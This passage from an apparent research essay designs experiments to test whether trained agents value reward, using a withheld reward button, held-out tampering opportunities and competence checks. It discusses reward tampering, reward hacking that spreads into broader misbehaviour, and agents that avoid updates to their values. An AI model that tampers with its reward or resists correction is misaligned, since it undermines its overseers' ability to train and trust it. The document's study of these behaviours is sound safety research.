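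If the robot knows that tidying is no longer rewarded during the test, it must choose between reward without the task and the task without reward, which are exactly the options in Turner's definition. If the supervisor still rewards tidying, the button has to give more reward than tidying does, and a robot that cares somewhat about both reward and tidying could choose either, depending on the amounts. In both versions, only the robot's first choice is clear evidence of what it values, because after a rewarded press it may press again out of habit.

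A robot that leaves the rubbish and presses the button may want reward, a correlate of reward that the experimenter failed to hide, or control over changes to its values. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the button to make sure nobody updates its values in ways it wouldn't endorse, and calls this power-seeking as opposed to reward-seeking. The two motives lead to different behaviour once the robot has the button, since a reward-seeking robot has to press it, while a power-seeking one could lock it in a drawer.

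A robot that keeps tidying may value a tidy room. It may instead have failed to understand the button, in which case the result is not evidence about its aims. Or it may understand the button and avoid it because it expects that training on a rewarded press would change what it wants. This last robot does not value reward above tidiness, but it might behave differently if it knew that its weights were frozen.

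Turner and Steiner disagree about how this test would come out, at least for some agents. Turner expected that an agent that comes to understand the button only late in training won't want to press it as fast as possible. Steiner replied that Agent57, a DeepMind system built to explore, or a successor to it, would press the button as soon as it worked out how. Steiner thought that much the same features let an agent succeed at Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare, and make it act as if reward motivated it. Turner hadn't looked at Agent57 but expected it not to pursue reward in the cases the essay covers. An experimenter could check these predictions by running the test on agents trained with several algorithms, including one that explores deliberately.

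Hubinger proposed a related design in which the environment contains a side-channel that the agent can use to boost its reward in the next episode. The channel is present throughout training, but an algorithm that credits each action only with reward from its own episode does not directly reinforce using it. In one variant, the experimenter gives the agent enough information for even a naive planner to work out what the channel does. An agent that then used the channel would be acting on an inference about reward. One commenter pointed out that some training schemes would favour such behaviour anyway. If the algorithm scrambled the network after every failed episode and left it alone after every success, then over a long enough run the surviving agents would be those that act to make future episodes succeed. The design therefore works only if the experimenter knows what the algorithm selects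 for.

No one seems to have published a run of the withheld-button test either. The closest experiment tested a frozen policy in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, but the policy had no information about what the switch was for.

### Practising some manipulations and holding others back

Offering a robot a new way to tamper with its reward helps explain why it presses a familiar button. Suppose the robot learns in training to use a red button, a foot pedal and a pull cord, each of which raises the reward signal. The test replaces them with a keypad that the robot has never touched but knows has the same effect. If the robot had been acting purely out of habit, it would have no reason to use the keypad.

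The choice of trained manipulations affects what the robot is likely to carry over. Suppose that in the earlier toy robot's network each device has a feature for its own appearance, and they all share a feature for raising the reward signal. All the weights start at zero. Whenever the robot uses a device and earns reward, the update adds the same amount to the weight for that device's appearance and to the shared weight. The shared weight is therefore always the sum of the others:

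$$w_{\text{reward}} = w_{\text{button}} + w_{\text{pedal}} + w_{\text{cord}}$$

When the robot has practised equally on each training device, the unfamiliar keypad scores three times as high as a familiar red button that the robot knows is disconnected. If the robot had trained only on the red button, the two would score the same. Training on a wider variety of devices makes the robot more strongly favour devices that share only their effect on reward with the ones it trained on.

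Turner describes a similar effect for tasks done without tampering in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward may be reinforced in all of them, while thinking specific to one task is reinforced only in that task. But such training equally favours simply doing the tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to any feature that the trained manipulations share. If the button, pedal and cord are all near the supervisor's desk, the robot could learn to go to the desk, and would then approach a keypad there because of its location. The held-out manipulation should therefore have as few as possible of the incidental features that the trained ones share.

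The experimenter therefore has to choose how much the held-out manipulations differ from the trained ones. Pressing the same red button on another wall differs very little. Using a keypad that triggers the supervisor's button differs more, and editing the file in which the computer stores the reward differs more still, because it calls for different actions and affects a different part of the process. If the robot takes only the first of these opportunities, it has probably learned something about buttons. If it also edits the file, such a narrow explanation is harder to defend.

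The distance between a new opportunity and what the agent has practiced has to be measured by how the opportunity looks to the agent. In the task with the bucket and the tomatoes that Opryshko and colleagues used, the reward model from the practice phase gave predictions that followed the inflated reward instead of the true state of the tomatoes, even though a person would say that wearing the bucket is nothing like watering plants. The model's only input is the cells, which look like a well-watered garden through the bucket, so an agent that seeks that view is doing what it learned in practice.

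At the other extreme, the held-out behaviour can be of a completely different kind from the behaviours in training. Anthropic describes a language model that learned relatively harmless forms of specification gaming and went on to tamper with its reward. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has also tested language models on held-out exploits. This is therefore the only one of the three designs that researchers have clearly run in close to its full form.

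The drawback is that the agent has already earned reward for manipulation. If the robot uses the keypad, its practice with the button, pedal and cord taught it something more general than three separate habits. That doesn't show that a robot rewarded only for honest work would use it too, which is what withholding the button tests.

| Design | Training | Kept out of training | Test | If the agent follows the reward | If it does not |
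|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered display, proposed by Hubinger; no full run known | The task, with the previous reward in view | Any false reading | The display rewards something else | It uses the display, as a goal or as information | Its goal is in its weights, or it never learned to use the display |
| Withheld button; no run known | The task, with the button out of reach | Every press, and preferably the sight of one | Time for the button or the task | It wants reward, a remaining correlate or control of the button | It prefers the task, avoids being changed or does not understand the button |
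| Held-out manipulations; run on language models | Some manipulations that pay | Other manipulations | One of the others | It learned more than the practised moves | It has narrow habits or does not understand the new manipulation |

### How closely reward matches the task in training

An experimenter can reward the robot for exactly the right things, or let the supervisor make mistakes. In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Byrnes and Finnveden discussed how much this choice matters. Byrnes argued that an agent could keep valuing the task even if reward does not match it perfectly. If the agent came to like the task early on and understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where reward and the task diverge, much as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs.

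Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task nearly always agree and differ only in some extreme case, such as an AI seizing control of its reward. Finnveden found it less plausible if reward always differs a little from anything else the agent might reasonably pursue, as it does when people rate an AI's answers. Byrnes agreed that a steady advantage matters when other things are equal, but said they may not be. Regularization, a common addition to training that favours some settings of the weights over others, could keep one policy in place even if another consistently earned slightly more reward.

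A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose that in each episode the robot acts either on a motive for reward, with probability $p$, or on a motive for tidiness, and that the motive for reward earns $\varepsilon$ more on average. Treating the motives as two options in the softmax policy from before, the log-odds of acting for reward rise per episode by an average of

$$2\alpha\, p(1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

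Suppose a robot gains 0.02 points per episode by exploiting its supervisor's mistakes, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the robot starts out acting for reward in one episode in 100, the average update takes about 27,000 episodes to raise that to one in two. If it starts at one in a million, this takes about 250 million episodes. A small, constant advantage can therefore make the motive common, but only if the motive is already present to some extent. If regularization disfavours the motive by the equivalent of 0.03 points per episode, the net update is negative and the motive fades.

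A single large mistake, worth 10 extra points in a case that comes up once in 500 episodes, has the same average advantage of 0.02 as the small mistakes, so the formula gives the same push. But a robot that sees the rare case coming can avoid it, and then the 10 points never enter an update, whereas it can't avoid a small discrepancy that occurs in every episode.

The training regime affects what we can learn from the withheld button. If reward matched the task exactly throughout training, no update favoured pursuing reward over doing the task. It would then be striking if the robot went for the button, because it would have come to value reward, or some correlate of it, without being trained to put reward ahead of the task. If it keeps tidying, we learn little about robots whose supervisors make mistakes.

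If training includes rare cases in which the reward diverges widely from the task, the experimenter has to check the logs for what the robot did in them. If it exploited even one of them and earned the reward, the button is a new example of a kind of manipulation it has already practised. If it met such cases and consistently declined to exploit them, that fits Byrnes's account, and refusing the button at the test would continue the pattern. If it never met one, it has in practice trained on a reward that matched the task perfectly.

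Training with small discrepancies throughout most resembles how companies train language models on human ratings. A robot that keeps tidying after such training is better evidence against Finnveden's expectation than one trained on a perfect reward, because it had a steady incentive to pursue reward and still didn't press the button. If it does press the button, the supervisor's mistakes may be responsible, but the robot may also have learned to pursue whatever fools the supervisor. Researchers can isolate the effect of the mistakes by starting two groups of robots from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, and training one group with an accurate supervisor and the other with a careless one. If only the second group presses the button, the supervisor's carelessness caused the difference.

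## Making sure the agent understands what it has never used

These comparisons all assume that the robot understands the button. A robot that doesn't know what the button does will keep tidying, just like one that knows and doesn't care. Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn what something does by trying it and collecting the reward, which the test rules out.

Some invented numbers show what ignorance costs the experimenter. Suppose a robot that values reward and understands the button presses it 90% of the time, while any other robot presses it 5% of the time by accident. Let $q$ be the chance that a robot that values reward understands the button. When the robot does not press, the odds that it values reward change by a factor of

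$$\frac{1 - [0.9q + 0.05(1-q)]}{0.95}$$

An experimenter might start at even odds that the robot values reward. If $q$ is 0.95, the factor is 0.15, and the chance falls to about 13%. If $q$ is 0.1, the factor is 0.91, and the chance falls only to 48%, so the experimenter has learned almost nothing.

### Why a small agent may fail on any new object

A small network trained from scratch has no general knowledge to draw on. Suppose one of its inputs, $x_j$, is 1 when a red button is in view and 0 otherwise. The update to the weight from this input to unit $i$ is proportional to $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ measures how a change in that unit would have affected the training objective. If no red button appears in training, $x_j$ is always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value (or shrinks towards zero if the training includes regularization). That weight first takes effect when the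 button comes into view during the test. The robot might veer towards the button or turn in circles, and neither would have anything to do with reward. A real camera has no single input for red buttons, but unfamiliar combinations of pixels can cause a similar problem.

The experimenter could keep the button in view throughout training, behind glass. That removes the surprise, but the robot may still not learn anything it can use. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic finding that rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water they pass in a maze, but rush to the food if they later return hungry. Lampinen and colleagues built a version for artificial agents, using grid mazes with 20 objects each. In every maze, 15 objects served as destinations during training. The other five never did, although the agents passed them many times.

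When the agents had to find one of those five objects, they did far worse than when they had to reach a familiar destination from a new starting point. Some of their successes came from wandering until they bumped into the object. The agents trained by reinforcement learning also had to reconstruct what they saw, so they could not have ignored the objects. A robot that has seen a button behind glass a thousand times may likewise have trouble getting to it when it first has a reason to.

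### Showing the robot, or giving the button another job

Another robot could press the button while the first one watches. If the watcher earns no reward and expects none, $R - B$ is zero in the policy-gradient formula, so the update is also zero. Watching then changes the policy only if the robot has another training objective, such as predicting what it will see next. The experimenter could train it to imitate what it sees, but that directly raises the probability of pressing. Even a robot that understands the demonstration perfectly has only seen the other robot's reward go up, and it still has to infer that the button would raise its own.

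A better version gives the robot a memory and puts the demonstration in it at test time. When Lampinen and colleagues gave their maze agents memories of relevant earlier episodes, the agents found the held-out objects significantly more often, though still much less reliably than the familiar ones. The agents also needed practice at learning within an episode, since one that had trained only on single-task episodes failed on the held-out objects even with the memories.

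So the tidying robot would need practice too. A colleague could show it which lever opens a cupboard, and the robot could then earn reward by opening the cupboard itself. This rewards the robot for copying, though not for tampering. A robot that has learned to copy its colleagues will press the reward button because a colleague just did. To check for this, the experimenter can also demonstrate a sham button, which looks the same and takes as much effort to press but doesn't affect reward. A robot that is only copying should press either button.

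The button could also have a harmless job during training, such as switching on a lamp over a dark corner. The robot then learns what the button looks like, how to reach it and how hard to push. But the lamp helps it find rubbish, which earns reward, so training also strengthens the habit of pressing. If the experimenter later connects the button to the reward signal, the robot may press it just because the corner looks dark. A sham button with the same history as a lamp switch would help here as well, since habit alone wouldn't lead the robot to prefer one to the other. The robot would still have to find out from somewhere that one of the buttons now changes its reward, because using them as lamp switches doesn't teach it that.

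### Whether a planning agent would work it out

An agent that plans with a model of the world can predict the result of an action it has never taken. Cannell relied on this in the dispute under *Reward is not the optimization target* over whether an agent would avoid a high-reward blueberry that would change what it wants. Cannell said one could run EfficientZero in scenarios like this, and bet that it would go for the blueberry. EfficientZero is a more data-efficient descendant of MuZero, which reached superhuman play in Go and chess by planning with a learned model. Cannell added that an agent that avoided such changes couldn't learn at all, because every better plan it discovers is also a high-reward option that would change what it wants.

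Turner answered that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before anyone knew about reward circuitry, so an agent might foresee the change in its values without a theory of reward. He wasn't sure when an agent would bypass its own planner to avoid that change.

Both were discussing an agent that already foresees what the blueberry does, but a real program has to get that foresight from its model. MuZero's model turns the current situation into an internal state, then predicts the next internal state and the reward for each action it considers. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the part that predicts the next state learns only from how well the model predicts rewards, values and the agent's own policy, not from predicting what the agent will see. A button behind glass affects none of these, so training doesn't push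 the model to represent it. Adding a requirement to predict observations made the model slightly more accurate but did not change MuZero's behaviour much.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate these models are for actions the agent rarely takes. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 more on the Atari game Breakout. At each sampled moment, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the true ones for every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. When the agents had to plan without guidance from their usual policy, planning failed completely in the lander task and in Breakout.

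Those were unusual actions among familiar objects, and an unfamiliar button is probably harder. However, He and colleagues caution that their conclusions don't carry over directly to programs with additional training objectives, such as EfficientZero. EfficientZero also trains its model to keep its predictions consistent with what happens next, so it may learn more about a button it has only seen. But it learns to predict reward from the rewards it has received, and none of them followed a button press. It could still predict the reward correctly by analogy with other objects, which would be interesting in itself, but we shouldn't assume that it will.

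Even a perfect model is no help if the planner never considers the button. MuZero decides which action to simulate next by choosing the one with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the current estimate of the action's value, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives it, and $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the length of the search. Suppose there are two options, and the search values tidying at 0.5 and the unexamined button at 0. If the policy gives the button a 1% chance, the search first tries it after about 1,600 simulations. If the policy gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the search needs about 1.6 billion simulations. A robot with an ordinary search budget would keep tidying in both cases, without ever simulating the button press. He et al. found that this dependence on the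 policy helps MuZero, since it keeps the search to actions that the model predicts well.

A model can also overestimate the reward for pressing the button. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. If the robot's model predicted a huge reward for touching anything red, the robot would rush to the button without understanding what it does. The experimenter can check for this by reading the planner's predictions before the test. The model should predict a high reward for pressing the reward button and no unusual reward for pressing the sham button or the wall.

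To get the model to that point, the experimenter might add recordings of another robot's presses to its training data. This is easy to get wrong because MuZero trains its reward, policy and value predictions on every recorded step, and only the reward prediction should be trained on these recordings. Training the policy on them too would train the robot to press. MuZero also reruns its search on old recordings with its latest network to produce new training targets. On these recordings, the search would favor pressing because it leads to reward, and the new targets would train the policy to press.

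Other planning agents, such as the Dreamer programs, train their policies entirely on episodes that the model simulates. Such an agent can be rewarded for simulated presses even if the log of its real episodes contains none, so the experimenter has to check the simulated episodes as well.

Another reason to be careful with a planner like EfficientZero is that it chooses actions partly by adding up the reward it predicts, so it is partly a "reward-maximizer" in Wei Dai's sense by construction. If it understood the button and pressed it, Cannell would win the bet, but the result would be much weaker evidence about whether training makes an agent value reward when nobody has built that into its planner.

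### Telling a language model

An experimenter can tell a language model about a tampering opportunity in writing. For example, the task instructions might mention that a certain command sets the recorded score to its maximum. A capable model will understand this at once, without having to run the command or see it demonstrated.

But a model trained to follow instructions may take the sentence as a hint, because people don't usually mention a command unless they expect somebody to use it. The experimenter can weaken the hint by putting the fact in a manual among many similar facts, but the model may then overlook it.

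The alternative is to train the fact into the model's weights, for instance with synthetic document finetuning, which uses invented documents that treat a claim as true. Lampinen and colleagues discuss the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "X is Y's son" often can't say who Y's child is, even though it can easily work this out when the sentence is in its prompt. Similarly, a model trained on documents that say "this command raises the score" may not recall the command when it is looking for ways to raise its score. Hints and associations in the training text can sometimes help the model find the answer, but an experimenter who trains the fact in should test whether the model can name the command given the effect, as well as the effect given the command.

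### Cotra's template

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has described a general form of evidence that fits this problem. She expects powerful models trained on human feedback to "play the training game", which means working out what gets high reward and doing that, whatever the developers intended. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, she asks what experiments might change her mind and lists four steps. First, researchers show convincingly that a pretrained model has some capability, such as recognising the colour red. Second, they describe a training procedure that should favour using it, such as rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object. Third, they predict that the model will do something else specific, such as approach purple objects. Fourth, they show that the prediction was right.

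Many such results across different domains would probably change Cotra's views a lot, but she thinks they would be very hard to produce. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best policy. She wants to see people correctly predict such shortfalls repeatedly.

Another experiment that Cotra mentions shows why the first step matters. An agent learned to collect a gem that was always yellow, and when it later had to choose between gems and yellow things, it went for the yellow things. It may have recognised the gem's shape and followed colour anyway, or it may never have learned to tell shapes apart, in which case it wasn't choosing colour over shape. If the researchers had first shown that the agent could recognise the shape, its preference for yellow would be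 stronger evidence of what it valued.

For the reward button, the capability is knowing that the button raises the reward signal and being able to act on that knowledge. The training in the second step cannot reward the robot for using this knowledge on the button, because that would reward tampering. It has to favour attention to reward in some other way, such as through a supervisor whose small mistakes let a robot that notices them get more reward. The researchers then commit to a prediction about the button and run the test. In Cotra's version, they predict that the agent will not use what it knows, because that result would reassure her. The same steps work for someone who predicts that it will, and they keep either side from explaining the result away afterwards.

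### A competence check that doesn't pay for tampering

Demonstrating the capability requires finding out whether the agent knows what the button does, without reinforcing button presses. One approach is to look for the knowledge inside the network. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) used the internal units of a navigation agent to predict facts such as whether a target was visible or a place was reachable. An experimenter could look in the same way for units that reflect whether the button is live. Finding none would not prove that the agent doesn't know what the button does. When the researchers removed half of the units that had predicted none of their chosen concepts, the agents' performance dropped sharply, which suggested that those units encoded information the researchers had not looked for.

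Showing that an agent knows something doesn't show that it can use the knowledge either. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on codebooks that translate 40 symbols into other symbols. A network could recite a codebook correctly and, when given the codebook, encode a message with any of its symbols. But when it had to encode from memory, using only symbols it had never practised with in that codebook, it scored close to zero. Similarly, a robot that can report what the button does may be unable to use that fact while tidying.

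So the check should require the robot to use the button's effect, and it can be run on a copy of the robot. Suppose that during training the robot also earns reward for making the room match a picture card, which might show the lamp lit or the cupboard open. No card ever shows the supervisor's reward panel. After training, the experimenter copies the robot's network, freezes the copy's weights, and gives it a card that shows the panel with a higher number. If the copy goes to the button, it knows what the button does and can use it in a plan. Because its weights are frozen, reward can't reinforce anything it does, and the experimenter deletes it afterwards. The original robot, which goes on to the real test, has still never pressed the button.

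One success could be luck. A copy that picks at random among four devices each time will get at least eight out of ten right about four times in 10,000, so eight would be a reasonable pass mark if the experimenter sets it in advance. A second round should move the wire to a different device and give the copy a way to find out. A copy that understands will switch to the new device, while one that is merely drawn to red buttons will not. The experimenter should also put a harmless new object, such as a kettle, in the room and confirm that the robot still tidies normally around it.

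If the copy fails, the experimenter can't count the original's tidying as evidence that it doesn't value reward. Judging by the maze results, many small agents would fail. No one seems to have run a check like this with a button that controls reward. Until someone does, we can learn very little from a small agent leaving such a button alone.

### When the agent has already read about reward

Before any reinforcement learning begins, language models have already learned about reward signals, programs that cheat their graders, and fictional machines that seize control of their own reward. The experimenter therefore needs to teach them very little, but cannot assume that their response to a tampering opportunity comes from training with reward.

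Turner had argued that reward-seeking would probably have to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and that the agent would have no information about reward at that stage. That seemed to fit people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner no longer endorses the argument, because language models already have information about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He has said that in 2022 he did not yet understand language models deeply and was mostly picturing a robot and somebody with a reward button.

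Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, for three reasons. The one that follows most directly from the retraction is that reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward if they are present when it starts. A motive with a small, steady advantage becomes common much sooner if it starts out more common, and pretraining could make a motive for reward more common before reinforcement learning begins.

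Turner has also come to think that it is easier to give models goals, including bad ones. A developer could probably get a language model to put reward first just by telling it to. The developer could also train the model to do this unprompted, by including the instruction while the model generates its attempts and then removing it from the training examples.

Turner's remaining reason is that a model learns from its training text that smart AIs always seek reward, later comes to see itself as a smart AI, and acts out the stereotype. His retraction is narrow, however. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he still rejects the idea that reward is an agent's goal by definition.

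The stereotype matters a great deal for the test. A language model that abandons its task to raise its score might do so because training with reward made it value reward, or because AIs do that in the stories it has read. Some experimental evidence supports the second explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave notably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The score covers misaligned behaviour in general, so it doesn't show that text about AI makes models tamper with reward, but it would be odd if tampering were an exception.

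What a model has read about cheating also affects what it learns from being rewarded for cheating. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models rewarded for cheating began to misbehave more broadly. This broader misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the models on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad.

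One control is to offer the button to a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. If it tampers as often as the finished model, reinforcement learning did not produce the behaviour. If only the finished model tampers, the stereotype may still have contributed, because training may have strengthened a role the model learned from text. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give the same reinforcement learning to models that had read different things about AI. In a made-up example, tampering rises from 2% to 12% in models that had read the usual stories, and from 0% to 1% in models that had not. Most of the rise would then depend on the stories, although reinforcement learning was also needed to produce it. Turner's criteria for settling his predictions include a replication in a model that has read nothing about AI.

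Removing that text may remove the model's knowledge along with the stereotype. A model that has never read about reward or training may not understand what the button is for, which is the same problem as with the ignorant robot. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, as Tice and colleagues did, preserves the knowledge. But a model that has read thousands of stories about AIs that decline to cheat might leave the button alone because it has learned a new stereotype from them. Documents like those in MacDiarmid and colleagues' work, which change what cheating implies about an AI without saying whether AIs cheat, come closer to what the test requires. The model would still have to pass the same competence check before and after the change.

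## Running the trial and reading the result

Once a copy of the tidying robot passes its competence check, the experimenter can put the button within reach of the original robot and see what the robot does, under conditions that leave as few explanations for its behavior as possible.

### Before the first trial

Before running any trials, the experimenter writes down what will count as a press, how many trials there will be, and which results would count for or against the view that the robot values reward. Otherwise, if the robot touches the button and then goes back to the rubbish, it is too easy to decide afterwards that it was only exploring, or that it was tempted.

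A recent experiment on small agents shows why these rules should come first. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports on agents that had to get through a locked door on a grid and received a supplementary reward as well as the task reward. Some also had a free "reset" action that let them tamper with the supplementary reward. Before collecting any data on tampering, the researchers registered a prediction that learning would collapse in the agents with this action. As predicted, all 20 agents without the action solved the task, but only 4 of the 20 with it did. The researchers had also fixed a rule for labelling the result, which classed the behaviour as "wireheading-like", after an old term for stimulating one's own reward.

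The press counts alone could have supported very different interpretations. Near the end of training, the agents typically pressed 46 to 48 times in each completed episode, which could suggest a strong preference for pressing. But they pressed on only 7.9% of their steps, whereas choosing at random would have given 14.3%, which could suggest restraint. The agents' choices were in fact still fairly random. Their entropy, a standard measure of randomness, was about 1.5, compared with 0.4 for agents without the reset action and the 1.9 that choosing evenly among seven actions would give. The reset action was available throughout training, so this was not a test of an untried opportunity, but press counts in such a test would be just as easy to misread.

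Next, the experimenter searches the training logs for any use of the manipulation or anything similar. For the robot, similar actions might include nudging the supervisor's hand or pressing some other switch that raises the reward signal. A list like this will miss some cases, so the experimenter should also compare the reward in each episode with a separate record of what went into the bin, and examine every episode where the reward rose but no rubbish went in.

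The search has to cover every episode. If one episode in 100 contained a press, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Finding none in a sample of that size therefore suggests that the rate is below 1%, but a training run of 100,000 episodes could still contain almost 1,000 presses. In the two-option policy from earlier, eight rewarded presses were enough to make pressing more likely than tidying. If the search finds a rewarded press, the experimenter can go back to a checkpoint from before the press and train again without the button.

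### Setting up the choice

The experimenter then freezes the robot's weights, so that training on the first press cannot make a second more likely. The experimenter must also reset the robot's memory to the same state before each trial, because an agent with a memory can learn from one press to the next even with frozen weights, as Gwern's lever-pulling network did.

Freezing the weights has a drawback if the robot knows about it. A robot that values the reward signal only because it enters the weight update would have no reason to press once updates have stopped. An alternative is to give each trial a fresh copy of the robot, leave training on, and delete the copy afterwards. Each copy then makes its first choice before any update can affect it. Running the trial both ways would show whether freezing makes a difference.

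Each trial has to force a choice between the task and reward. The robot might get one minute, enough time to clear the room or reach the button but not both, and it knows that tidying will earn no reward this time. If it had time for both, a press on the way to the bin would show only that the robot values reward enough to make a small detour. The experimenter should also record when the robot does neither, since a robot that drives in circles has not chosen the task over reward.

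A coin toss decides whether the button in each trial is the reward button or the sham, and the robot can tell which from a tag. The experimenter varies the button's position and the tags' colours so that a preference for one wall or colour can't produce a difference. Someone who doesn't know the result of the toss scores the recordings. If the robot presses the reward button much more often than the sham, the likely reason is the connection to reward.

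The buttons still differ in another way, because only the reward button does anything. A third button that dims a light in the corridor would show whether the robot just prefers buttons that do something. Højmark and colleagues used a similar control in their study of language models and graders. Besides the grader, users and company leadership, they included an invented EU law on coding style, which they expected to matter least to the model.

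The experimenter also varies how much of the task the agent gives up by pressing. In some trials a press means leaving one bottle on the floor, and in others it means leaving the whole room untidy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, that could fill up a "satiation" signal that formed part of their reward. In both tasks tested, the agents filled up the signal and left the task unsolved, but a modest penalty on that action was enough to restore the task. Someone who tested the agents only without the penalty might conclude that they care about nothing but the signal, or, after testing them only with it, that they aren't interested in the signal. These agents could also tamper during training, so the study is evidence about what they learned to do with and without the penalty, and weaker evidence about how an agent would treat an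 action it had never tried.

Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked, so the tampering agents were giving up reward as well as neglecting the task. This suggests a useful extra condition for the robot, in which the supervisor gives 20 points for a clean room in some trials while the button gives 10. A robot that wants as much reward as possible should tidy, while one that favors the button regardless of reward will still press it.

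Finally, the experimenter repeats all of this with robots that trained separately, each from its own random starting weights.

### What the counts can show

All the counts in this example are invented. The robot gets 200 trials with the reward button and 200 with the sham. If it presses in a share $p_1$ of the first group and $p_2$ of the second, the usual approximate 95% interval for the gap is

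$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{200} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{200}}$$

Suppose the robot presses the reward button in 24 trials (12%) and the sham in 20 (10%). The gap is 2 points, give or take 6, so the true difference could be anything from 4 points in favour of the sham to 8 points in favour of the reward button. This result doesn't show whether the robot is more likely to press one button than the other. The experimenter would need about 3,800 trials with each button to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points.

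Now suppose the robot presses the reward button in 156 trials (78%) and the sham in 20 (10%), as before. The gap is 68 points, give or take 7, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The 10% is an estimate of how often the robot presses for reasons unrelated to reward, so reporting the 78% alone would overstate the effect.

If the robot never presses the reward button in 300 trials, its true rate of pressing is below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the training logs. With no presses in 30 trials, the rate could still be almost 10%.

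These figures describe one robot, but the experimenter usually wants to know about the training method, and more trials with the same robot add little information about that. For example, a method might produce two kinds of robot in equal numbers, one that presses in 95% of trials and one that presses in 5%. The average for the method is 50%, but 200 trials with a single robot will give a figure near 95% or near 5%, with a narrow interval that excludes 50%.

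Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. With $k$ robots and $m$ trials each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between robots. In this example $\rho$ is 0.81. For estimating the method's average, 200 trials with one robot are worth about 1.2 independent observations, and 20 trials with each of ten robots are worth about 12.

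Separately trained agents can differ widely, as Lange and Sprekeler's networks did. In the locked-door experiment, 4 of the 20 agents with the reset action still solved the task, so a researcher who had trained only one agent could have reached either conclusion. Ten copies of one checkpoint count as one robot because they all come from the same training run. If ten separately trained robots all clearly prefer the reward button to the sham, the method probably produces such robots at least 74% of the time, since at a rate of 74% all ten would show the preference in only about 5% of trials ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

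Researchers can rarely afford to train a large language model ten times. Højmark and colleagues took roughly 300 samples in each condition of their honesty experiment, enough to estimate a rate near 87% to within about 4 percentage points. But their evidence that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning comes from one run of one model family, which they list as a limitation.

### How far a result should move belief

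Suppose that agents that value reward press the button 60% of the time, that other agents press it 3% of the time, and that an observer starts with a 10% belief that this robot values reward. These numbers are invented as well. If the robot presses on its first trial, the observer's belief should become

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.03 \times 0.9} \approx 0.69$$

and if it refuses,

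$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.97 \times 0.9} \approx 0.04$$

A press is strong evidence that an agent values reward, because agents that value reward are 20 times as likely to press as agents that don't. A refusal is weaker evidence that an agent doesn't value reward. Agents that value reward still refuse 40% of the time, so agents that don't are only about 2.4 times as likely to refuse.

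The conclusion also depends on the observer's prior probability. One press should raise a prior of 1% to about 17%, and a prior of 50% to about 95%. The two press rates matter too, as the table shows for a prior of 10%.

| Assumption | Press rate if it values reward | Press rate if it does not | Belief after a press | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 3% | 69% | 4% |
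| Novelty attracts other agents too | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Reward-valuing agents expect a penalty | 10% | 3% | 27% | 9% |
| Reward-valuing agents rarely hold back | 90% | 3% | 77% | 1% |

Applying the formula again for each further press by the same robot would be a mistake. It would raise the observer's estimate from 69% to 98% after a second press and to nearly 100% after a third. But a robot that pressed because the button looked new will press again if its memory is wiped, because the button will look new again. Repeated trials show how reliably the robot presses, which matters for Turner's definition, but they do little to distinguish between the possible reasons for pressing.

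The experimenter could estimate the two rates by running the same trial on agents whose aims are already known. The first rate could come from language models deliberately trained to put reward first, using the recipe Turner suggested, and the second from models trained to put some other aim first. The estimates would be rough. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and they warn that this small amount of training probably produces surface patterns rather than deep preferences. An agent that came to value reward over a long training run might be more cautious about the button, or better at using it.

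### Other reasons to press, and to refuse

Novelty is the easiest rival explanation to test. If a robot presses the button because it has never been near one before, it should press the sham about as often as the real one. The sham also tests whether the robot learned to like how a button looks or moves, provided the two buttons match in both respects.

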